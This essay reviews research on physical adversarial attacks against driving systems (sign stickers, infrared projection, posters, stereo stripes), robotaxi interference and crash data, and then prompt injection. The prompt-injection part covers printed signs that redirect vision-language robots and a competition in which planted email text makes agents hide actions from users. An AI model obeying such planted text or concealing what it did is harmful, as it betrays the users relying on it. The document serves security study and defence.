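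Attacks on lidar usually use a laser instead of a pattern. The sensor treats each returning pulse as an echo of its own and calculates distance from the delay. In a spoofing attack, someone sends pulses timed to look like echoes, which adds points for an object that doesn't exist, or swamps the echoes from a real one. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list lidar among the parts of a driving system that adversarial examples threaten, along with vehicle detection, lane-finding and the prediction of other vehicles' paths. A spoofer has to keep a laser on a small sensor as the car moves, which takes more skill than putting up a poster.

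### How someone develops a pattern

The tiny pixel changes that fooled image classifiers in 2014 would mostly disappear in print. Printers can't reproduce them accurately, and from 20 metres away a whole sign may cover only a few dozen pixels. A physical pattern therefore has to be bolder, and it has to work from many positions. Its designer simulates those positions on a computer and looks for the pattern δ that minimises

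(average of L(ω(x + δ)) over many conditions ω) + λV(δ).

Here x is the picture of the sign, and each ω is one simulated combination of distance, angle, brightness and blur. L is a score that falls as the model gets closer to the error the attacker wants. V measures how conspicuous the pattern is, and λ sets how much weight that gets. A pattern that works only from straight ahead at noon has a high average L, so the search moves away from it. With white-box access, the designer can calculate which changes would help. Without it, they can try random changes and keep the ones that lower the score.

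In the best-known early example, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread a stop sign by putting black and white stickers on it. They combined real and simulated viewing conditions and knew the network's internal workings. The network was small and only classified signs, and no car was acting on its output.

That network turned out to be an easy target. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) designed stop-sign patterns for several networks, again with white-box access. They pinned the printed signs to a white wall, moved a camera towards them, and counted an attack as a success only if the network gave the particular wrong answer they had chosen. The 2018 design, trained on American signs, gave that answer every time. When trained on German signs, it did so less than 2% of the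 time for a discreet pattern and 39% of the time for a blatant one. The discreet pattern never worked on another design, whichever signs it was trained on, but the blatant pattern worked every time on the version trained on German signs. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that later researchers kept testing new attacks on the same two old networks, and that general-purpose image networks were usually harder to fool.

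### Infrared light

Camera sensors pick up some infrared light that people can't see. Many carmakers leave out the filters that would block it because the filters make cameras worse in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (February 2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues exploited this by shining an infrared torch through a printed film onto road signs, which still look ordinary to drivers. The equipment costs less than $50 and is small enough to hide behind a bush.

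The researchers tested cameras of a type common in driving systems, together with open-source recognition software. For some tests they mounted a camera in a moving car, but they did not use the car's own software. They assumed a black-box attacker who could show the classifier trial images and see its confidence in each answer, for example through a debugging interface.

Indoors, with the camera in its standard position, every pattern worked. The outdoor results were more varied:

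| Intended error | Camera still | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The still-camera column gives the share of ten patterns that worked, so 80% means eight of them. The moving-car column gives the share of video frames in which the software made the intended error as the car approached from 30 metres. In one drive, only one of 163 frames broke the run of wrong readings. Zimmer and colleagues infer that a tracker that checks for flicker would accept such a steady error. This is plausible, but they couldn't run the published systems that make this check. They didn't test above 30 km/h, for safety reasons.

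Daylight is the main limit on the attack. The physical tests were run at around 1,000 lux, a measure of how much light falls on a surface. In simulations with German signs, the attack turned stop signs into speed limits 76% of the time in near-darkness, 15% at 4,000 lux and about 1% at 5,000. In a separate study, researchers testing posters outdoors measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. The device as built would therefore be useful at dusk, at night or in deep shade, though a stronger lamp would let it work in brighter light.

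Transfer attacks also succeeded less often. In simulations that counted any wrong answer as a success, they worked 56% to 77% of the time on four other networks, compared with more than 95% on the network for which Zimmer and colleagues had computed the pattern. Three of the four were modern general-purpose designs, so this attack at least doesn't depend on the weakness of older designs.

### Posters and painted rims

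Tampering with a sign leaves evidence on it, but an appearing attack, which makes software detect a sign where there is none, can use a poster, a T-shirt or the back of a van instead. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that resemble graffiti or street art but that software detects as signs. The generator worked from a description of a sign with its identifying features replaced, such as a ghost in place of the word "STOP". They adjusted the output until a detector identified it as a stop sign.

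The researchers designed the posters using one detector, of which they had full knowledge. When they filmed the printed posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away, the software reported the intended sign in an average of 83.3% of video frames. Posters imitating a 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness, while the stop-sign posters fell from 85% in sunshine to 48% at night. On six other detectors not used in the design, the stop-sign posters succeeded in between 64% and 100% of frames.

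The team also showed images to 121 people. Only 21% thought that the poster contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought the poster was likely to appear in daily life, so "natural-looking" slightly overstates the result. The researchers also removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign. Without the word, 19% of people recognised the result as a stop sign, while the detector still found one in 82% of images. Without the shape, the figures were 35% and 62%. People seem to rely heavily on the word, and the software more on shape and colour, so a poster could contain something that only the software detects as a sign.

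To see whether the error would reach the brakes, Ma and colleagues ran a simulated self-driving car past the poster ten times, and it made an unnecessary stop every time. Posters from earlier studies never stopped it. The car detected those only at close range, too late to affect its decision. The share of frames can therefore mislead in either direction, because a few readings at 30 metres may matter more than many at five. Some production systems also remember a sign once they have read it. That helps an appearing attack, which may need only a brief success, and presumably makes hiding a sign harder. (The posters fooled the sign readers in two production cars as well, though the danger on the road depends on what a car does with the reading.)

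Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, tried to make tampering less noticeable by confining the pattern to a thin band around the sign's edge, away from the number or symbol that drivers look at. The band covered less than 10% of the image on average. A wider band fooled the software more often but hid more of the sign. The researchers tested classifiers alone and counted any wrong answer as a success. They printed signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs before giving them to the classifiers. The patterns fooled one network, whose workings the researchers knew, 78.3% of the time and three others between 43% and 52% of the time.

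These distances are very short. A sign that fits on A4 paper is at most 21 centimetres wide, so from 1.5 metres it looks about as large as a 60-centimetre road sign does from a little over four metres. A car at 50 km/h covers those four metres in a third of a second. Success was already falling with distance in the experiment, though the small prints may be part of the reason. Ji and colleagues used image-similarity formulas to judge how noticeable the bands were, and left tests on people for later.

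### Stripes and distance

Another group of attacks makes the car misjudge how far away something is. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does. If B is the distance between the lenses, f their focal length measured in pixels and d the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

Z = fB/d.

To find the shift d between the two images, the software has to match each point in the left image with the same point in the right one. Repeated patterns make this hard because many points look alike. Suppose the lenses are 0.3 metres apart, which *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in self-driving systems, and the focal length f is 1,000 pixels. An object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels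 match about equally well, so the software could place the object at 15 or 7.5 metres instead.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. A self-driving vehicle's perception system measured part of the car as closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations, several sensors and a real vehicle on a closed test site, and found the same weakness in conventional matching algorithms and AI models. The university's announcement gives no success rates and doesn't specify what the attacker knew. Because the ambiguity comes from the geometry of stereo vision, an attacker may need to know much less about the software than someone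 designing a false stop sign.

According to the Florida team, the pattern doesn't have to fill the scene, but a small one needs careful design. In an experiment in *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch of simple repeated texture had almost no effect, and the software estimated the distance to an object 7 metres away as 7.1 metres. Adding regular gaps between the repeated textures to form stripes made the patch much more effective.

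False depth can also hide an object. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, designed a camouflage texture that makes stereo software merge an object into its background. They fed the false depths into a complete driving-perception system, which then missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. Lidar or radar could reveal the error if the car has them and its software gives them enough weight.

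Stripes are also common, unlike the altered signs. A fence can produce the same ambiguity as the projected checkerboard without anyone intending to deceive, and Rampazzi said that it then "becomes a safety problem."

The case for separate robustness requirements assumes that attackers use inputs that would almost never occur naturally. That seems true of a poster optimised until a detector identifies it as a stop sign, but it is false for stripes, which exploit an ordinary fault that already adds to the average error rate. Engineers could have found this fault without considering attackers, by driving past enough fences, and repairing it should reduce accidents as well as attacks. The University of Florida team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a false match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead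 of just training them on more pictures of stripes.

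## Do these attacks work on production cars, and how much do they add to road risk?

Most of the attacks described so far fooled software that researchers had chosen and set up themselves. Carmakers keep their software secret, so anyone who wants to fool a car from the showroom usually has to rely on a transfer attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried this on four production cars. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who attacked KataGo.)

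The researchers tested four cars but name five recent models (a Tesla, a Toyota, a Nissan, a Mazda and a Hyundai) so that readers can't tell which car did badly. All four have driver-assistance software that reads signs through a camera and shows them to the driver. One reads stop signs, two read speed limits and one reads both.

### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

The team chose three published methods for using stickers to hide a sign from detectors. Each had already worked on models other than the one it was designed on. None of the code was public, so the team rebuilt the methods with advice from their inventors. They then used each method to design a pattern on each of two freely available detectors, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. With five pairings of car and sign, there were 30 combinations.

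The researchers drove each car towards each altered sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park in bright sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it.

| Car and sign | Does the car remember a sign it has seen? | Patterns that hid the sign, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 |
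| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign function, it worked every time. Overall, the attacks succeeded in six of 90 drives (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when patterns were transferred to other models. The original results also predicted poorly which patterns would work on these cars. One of the two successful methods had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. The method with the highest transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although it had previously fooled an unnamed production car.

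The 6.67% average success rate is a fair forecast for someone who picks a pattern and a car at random, but an attacker who can rent the right car can test the patterns first. Testing 14 signs three times each took the researchers a little over two hours per car, so an attacker could try all six patterns in an afternoon and keep the one that works. That attacker would apparently succeed every time against Car 2's stop-sign function and never against the other functions with these patterns. An average attack success rate can mislead for the same reason as an average error rate, because attackers can choose the cases where the system fails.

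Each combination was tested in only three drives, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But if many of the 28 failures had been of that kind, some combinations would have given mixed results, and none did. The researchers also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate looks high because it counts all five brands and assumes that every car of a brand reads signs the same way.

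### Signs that a car remembers

While testing, Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars didn't simply display what the camera was seeing. So they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory and dropped it only after passing that spot. An ordinary tracker typically drops a sign within three seconds after it disappears.

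This memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose that a car has m separate moments at which it could register a sign, and that an attack works at each of them with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work at every moment, because a single correct reading is enough for the car to remember. The chance of that is

pᵐ.

To make the car see a sign that isn't there, the attack has to work only once, so the formula for repeated tries applies:

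1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

| Moments at which the car could register a sign | Chance of hiding a sign, at 90% per moment | Chance of faking a sign, at 10% per moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Over 20 looks, a hiding attack that nearly always works on a single look will usually fail, while a weak appearing attack will usually succeed.

A slower car gets more chances to see a sign. The cars on the roof approached from about 50 metres away, which takes around 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If a car needs a one-second look to remember a sign, it gets roughly 20 chances at 5 mph and only about four at 30 mph. The researchers kept to the slow speed for safety, but it probably made signs harder to hide than they would be on a street.

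But successive moments in a real approach are not independent. The stickers stay the same and the light barely changes, so a pattern that fools the camera now will probably fool it a second later. If a pattern either works for the whole approach or doesn't work at all, memory makes no difference. The all-or-nothing results on the roof suggest that real approaches are closer to this extreme than to the independence assumed in the table.

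Memory also can't explain why some cars resisted the attacks and one didn't. Car 1 has no such memory, yet all six patterns failed on it. Car 2 remembers stop signs and was the only car fooled. The researchers suggest only that memory may be one major factor. They also speculate that a manufacturer may have tuned its software to avoid false alarms or may be slow to adopt newer models, but nobody outside the company can check either explanation.

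Memory helps explain the gap between the laboratory figures and the road tests. Earlier researchers mostly counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked, whereas a driver cares whether the car ever registers the sign. Wang and colleagues ran the three hiding methods on six research detectors and found that the patterns worked in 39.1% of frames on average, but calculated that a car with memory would miss the sign only 12.6% of the time. For one method that can both hide and fake signs, they estimated a 12.4% chance of hiding a sign from an unfamiliar detector and a 64.2% chance of faking one.

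The team calculated these results and didn't test fake signs on the cars. But the results are consistent with those of Ma and colleagues, whose posters worked on two production cars.

The estimates for hiding signs may also understate the risk. An attack counts as failed in them if the car reads the sign at any point before passing it. One method, used on a detector whose workings the attacker fully knew, hid a stop sign in nearly every frame from beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph needs more than 10 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so a car that first read the sign at that range would still run through the junction, though the attack would count as failed.

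The effect of misreading, as in the infrared attacks that made cars read one speed limit as another, is harder to predict. If the car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to fool it from far away. The speed limit it shows depends on what it reads in the last few metres if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues left that question for another study.

### From a dashboard to a robotaxi

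In most of these cars, a successful attack removes a symbol from a display. The driver can still see the real sign and is responsible for stopping.

A robotaxi has no driver to catch the mistake, but it usually has more to check the camera against. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sends its cars only onto urban roads that it has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). A map that records a stop sign should help when stickers hide the sign from the camera, depending on how the software resolves the conflict between map and camera. The cars in the rooftop tests had no such help, since no map shows a sign that somebody has just put up on a car park.

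Maps are less useful against fake signs, because a robotaxi has to obey temporary signs that aren't on any map. Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, got Waymo's cars to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a public list of AI incidents. Nobody was hurt. The motoring site Carscoops adds that the trick also worked from the pavement, but only some of the time after dark. Carr thinks the car may have classified him as a construction worker holding a sign. If so, stopping was a reasonable mistake, because a car that didn't stop for him might not stop for real construction workers either.

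The T-shirt needed no optimisation and no knowledge of the software. But it is one man's demonstration, with no count of failures, and no published test of robotaxis seems to be as systematic as the one on the car-park roof.

### What people actually do to driverless cars

There seems to be no well-documented case of someone injuring people by doctoring a sign or deceiving a car's sensors. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, since investigators might mistake such a crash for an ordinary one. The interference people do report is much cruder.

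In a video posted in July 2023, the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel told viewers to put a traffic cone on the bonnet of a robotaxi. LAist reported that the cone confuses the sensors and shuts the car down. The group was campaigning against an expansion of the Waymo and Cruise services, which it accused of blocking buses and emergency vehicles. The group made it a rule to stay off bus routes and, in the video quoted by Fortune (2023), told viewers to make sure the car was empty.

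Other people have exploited the cars' caution by blocking their way. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls his Toyota in front of Waymo's cars, boxes them in with cones and throws eggs at them. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police attribute about 30 incidents to him since the service opened there in September 2026. Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who stood in front of a car and asked its passenger for her phone number while she told them to move.

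An attacker doesn't even need to be near the car. In July 2025, Riley Walz got 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. None of them took the ride, and each paid a $5 no-show fee, or $250 in total, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street In Pranksters DDOS Attack* (2025). The resulting build-up of cars led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning, Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*.

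In several of these cases, the software correctly identified a cone or a man in the road. The car stopped, as its designers intended, but then had no good way to deal with someone who meant to keep it there. A human driver could have got out and moved the cones. Better image recognition would not have helped the woman in the taxi.

The Denver case is also relevant to how often people will attack. Samsinger and colleagues predicted that attackers would face negligible penalties, and the Denver district attorney's office has declined to bring charges, saying the eggs did no damage. City officials are looking for another legal way to stop the man.

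### The crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its crashes and those of human drivers in the same areas, based on crash reports that US regulators require. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
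| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

That amounts to about 180 injury crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 1,020. The count includes crashes that were other people's fault. The human figure is corrected upward because police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The comparison leaves out motorways, and Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

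The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's safety figures using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, very close to the company's own number. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. This varied a good deal between cities, and in Austin the cars did 4% worse than people, though over relatively few miles.

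These records include any crashes caused by interference, so they measure the total error rate in the break-even formula, not just the ordinary one. If a doctored sign or a cone had led a Waymo into a crash that hurt someone, that crash should be among the 180. Even if attackers had caused all 180, which is very unlikely, the cars' injury rate would still have been less than a fifth of the human rate. Deliberate interference therefore added very little to the injuries in crashes with these cars up to mid-2026.

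Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police record human crashes. If a Waymo brakes for a fake sign and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the comparison omits the injury. Needless braking can also cause rear-end collisions, the crash type in which Waymo's advantage is smallest. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half their total, against 169 expected of human drivers. Nothing suggests that fake signs caused any of these crashes, but a campaign of fake signs would probably increase this type first.

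Other harms involve no crash, so crash rates per million miles don't count them. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports an act of vandalism that left a passenger unable to get away and in grave danger.

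### Someone who wants a crash

Most people who have interfered with robotaxis so far wanted to stop them, as a protest, as a joke or out of spite. A robotaxi also stops when it is unsure, so these people were pushing the cars towards their safest response. Someone who wanted to hurt people would try to make a car keep going when it should stop. If nobody has seriously tried that, the record of 271 million miles of driving provides almost no evidence of how well it would work.

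Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, and Stumpf reports that they drive about 4 million miles a week. Attackers would therefore have to cause about 12 extra injury crashes every week to raise the fleet's injury crash rate to the human level. One person altering signs with tape is unlikely to manage that. A group that had found a flaw common to the whole fleet might sustain that rate for a few days by altering signs at dozens of busy junctions in one night. Waymo could then halt its cars, as it did after the 50 bookings, but only once somebody had noticed the pattern.

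There are reasons to expect few such attempts. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of California report, notes that an attack that works in tests may still deter real attackers because it is conspicuous, expensive or hard to set up. Anyone who only wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign, which also endangers human drivers.

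Attacks can become cheaper and easier, however. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which makes software for cars, told Hong that AI has greatly shortened the time attackers need to find and exploit weaknesses in connected vehicles. QNX profits from concern about security, and Abdelkader was talking about hacking in general, not about stickers on signs. But the rooftop tests show that attackers may face few obstacles. Two patterns built from published research defeated one production car's stop-sign function on every drive, although the researchers had never seen its software.

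## How do planted instructions redirect machines that read text?

Stickers and projected light make software misread a sign, but some machines that run on language models read the sign correctly and are misled by its words. Language models are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text how to continue any text they receive. Companies now use them to sort email, write software and operate web browsers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone tries to redirect a model by planting an instruction in a web page or email that it will read.

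### One stream of text

Suppose someone asks an assistant program to summarise the morning's email. The program combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails, in that order, into one long text. A language model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats. If the output includes a command to use a tool, for instance to send a message, the program carries it out. Developers call a program that can do this an agent.

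Nothing in this procedure forces the model to treat the emails only as something to summarise. Developers can put labels around the emails and train the model to give the developer's instructions priority. Both make attacks less likely to work, but neither rules them out, because the labels are more text and training only changes how likely the model is to follow an instruction planted in an email.

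In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form directly into a command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can't run the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because inside the model there is only a "next token".

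The altered digits and posters described earlier exploit differences between how networks and people see, and their designers needed either gradients or a lot of trial and error. A planted instruction is often an ordinary sentence, so an attacker needs little technical skill to write one and can reword it if it fails. Most people summarising a newsletter would see that such a sentence had nothing to do with them or their task.

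### Printed signs that give orders

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on machines that move. The researchers used vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. The model received images from a vehicle's cameras and chose an action, such as stopping or landing on a particular roof. The researchers then added a sign with a few words to the scene. In their black-box threat model, the attacker knew the developer's instructions to the model and could test signs on it beforehand, but couldn't touch the vehicle.

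They designed the signs in two stages. First, another language model suggested short phrases, received the results and suggested more. Then a search program tried combinations of phrase, lettering colour and background colour. Let π be one such combination, Iᵢ a camera image, g(Iᵢ, π) the same image with the sign added, p the developer's instructions and f the model's answer. The program looked for the π that maximises

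the number of images i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = the attacker's chosen answer.

Like the sticker patterns, signs work better on new views when they are designed for several views at once. In the landing task, signs designed for a single view succeeded 84% of the time on that view but 48% on new ones. Signs designed for several views succeeded 73% of the time on those views and 71% on new ones.

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer, with and without the sign. The images in the first three rows were not used to design the signs.

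| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks a roof for an emergency landing (simulated) | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone searches for a police car (simulated) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car chooses its next move (street photographs) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
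| Small robotic vehicle, sign beside its path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* both give a top rate of 95.5%, but the highest rate in the paper's results tables is 92.5%. For InternVL, the paper reports margins of up to 18 points either way, so the sign's effect on InternVL's driving is uncertain.

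GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL in every task without a sign, but more in every task with one. Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o is better at reading. A buyer who compared the two models by average error rate would therefore pick the more exploitable one. GPT-4o might still be the right choice. By the break-even formula, when the sign is on the obstacle, GPT-4o would wrongly drive on less often overall than InternVL unless attackers put up signs in more than about 28% of such encounters.

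For the tests on the robotic vehicle, the researchers placed a second vehicle in its way, so the correct answer was to stop. They printed the signs on paper and photographed the scene with the robot's camera in good and bad light. One of GPT-4o's written explanations mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but the model still chose to go ahead because the sign suggested that it was safe.

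In a separate simulation, the team let a drone fly the whole approach, with the view changing as it moved. Without a sign, it landed on the clear roof every time. With a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, it landed there in 92% of runs.

The wording mattered most. When the researchers used poorly chosen words and optimised only the colours, GPT-4o landed on the wrong roof about 6% of the time. Colour also had a large effect, at least in some tasks. In the landing task, well-chosen phrases worked 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in optimised ones, while in the police-car search the rates were 87% and 92%. Even an instruction that anybody can read may therefore work partly because of details that people would consider unimportant. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that researchers don't yet understand why such models respond as they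 do.

A conventional adversarial pattern, designed for the landing task with full knowledge of a third model, LLaVA, did much worse. It worked 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% when it covered 64%, but covering that much would be hard on a real roof. The signs were also easy to adapt. In examples with GPT-4o, the driving agent followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which bystanders might not understand.

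### How close are these machines to real cars?

The driving agent, DriveLM, is a research system that takes in six photographs from around the car, answers a series of questions about them and ends with an action such as braking or turning left. Burbano and colleagues gave it still photographs, so it had no later frames in which to correct a mistake. They also used general-purpose models and left models trained specially for driving to later work. They justify this by pointing out that some commercial drone controllers let users plug in general-purpose models.

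The robotic vehicle drove in the corridors of a university building, and the model's answer determined whether it moved. A robotaxi usually has lidar, radar and a map as well, any of which might reveal the obstacle. Burbano and colleagues say their attack isn't possible against simpler vision systems, which recognise objects but don't interpret sentences. Those systems probably include the sign readers in the four production cars tested on the car-park roof. The CHAI results therefore have little bearing on cars now on sale, and more on robots that developers may build. Cardenas expects vision-language models to play a major role in robots that interact with people.

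Such a robot can't protect itself by ignoring all text. Burbano and colleagues point out in their 2026 conference presentation of *CHAI* that the robot has to read stop signs, some legitimate signs move around, and it has no obvious way to tell which signs are genuine. The Arizona man in the stop-sign T-shirt posed the same problem for Waymo.

### Agents that read email and web pages

Software agents are already widely used, and they routinely read text from strangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports on tests the company ran or commissioned before release, describes how one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Extra copies of the email cost almost nothing to send, whereas someone trying to fool cars at a thousand junctions would have to put tape on a thousand signs.

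*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user gave no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and text planted in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

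Contestants found successful attacks on every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Some types of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Contestants could see the whole conversation before the planted text and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know as much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

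The rates are also averages over contestants of very different skill, and a few people accounted for much of the success, so an expert can do better. In a Gray Swan test that used only strong attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The single-attempt rate was about nine times the rate in the competition.

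Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. Gray Swan now maintains a benchmark of attacks from its competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives these results:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
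| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | not given | not given | 24–53% |

Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors and had an interest in the result. The figures for the Claude models also describe a product more than a single model, because an older model answered when Fable 5.1's filters flagged a request as a possible cyber or biological risk, which happened in 23% of runs. The switch made no clear difference to the success rate, but only five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, too few for a precise comparison.

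Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a computer through its screen. Sets of 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tasks that used other software tools. Results for earlier models, such as Opus 4.6, also varied by setting. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a rate of about 31% in a web browser before safeguards. In coding, attackers who adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. A company that reported only its coding result would understate the risk to someone using the browser.

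Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In November, the company released Claude Fable 5.2, which it describes as an upgrade to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### How much a low rate proves

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist over time because developers can train models against it. Anthropic warns in its report on Fable 5.1 that such tests can give a false sense of security, since a model that resists familiar attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts, while the September report gives it as 4.8%. The benchmark had gained nine scenarios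 and 670 attacks in between, which is probably the main reason for the rise.

The headline of The Decoder's article refers to a different result, that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That is a big improvement on Opus 4.8, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, which they aren't, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. According to the Fable 5.1 report, testers developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them on newer ones, and these attacks still succeed on recent models that lack additional safeguards. If the Opus 5 test worked the same way, it measured resistance to attacks developed against a different model.

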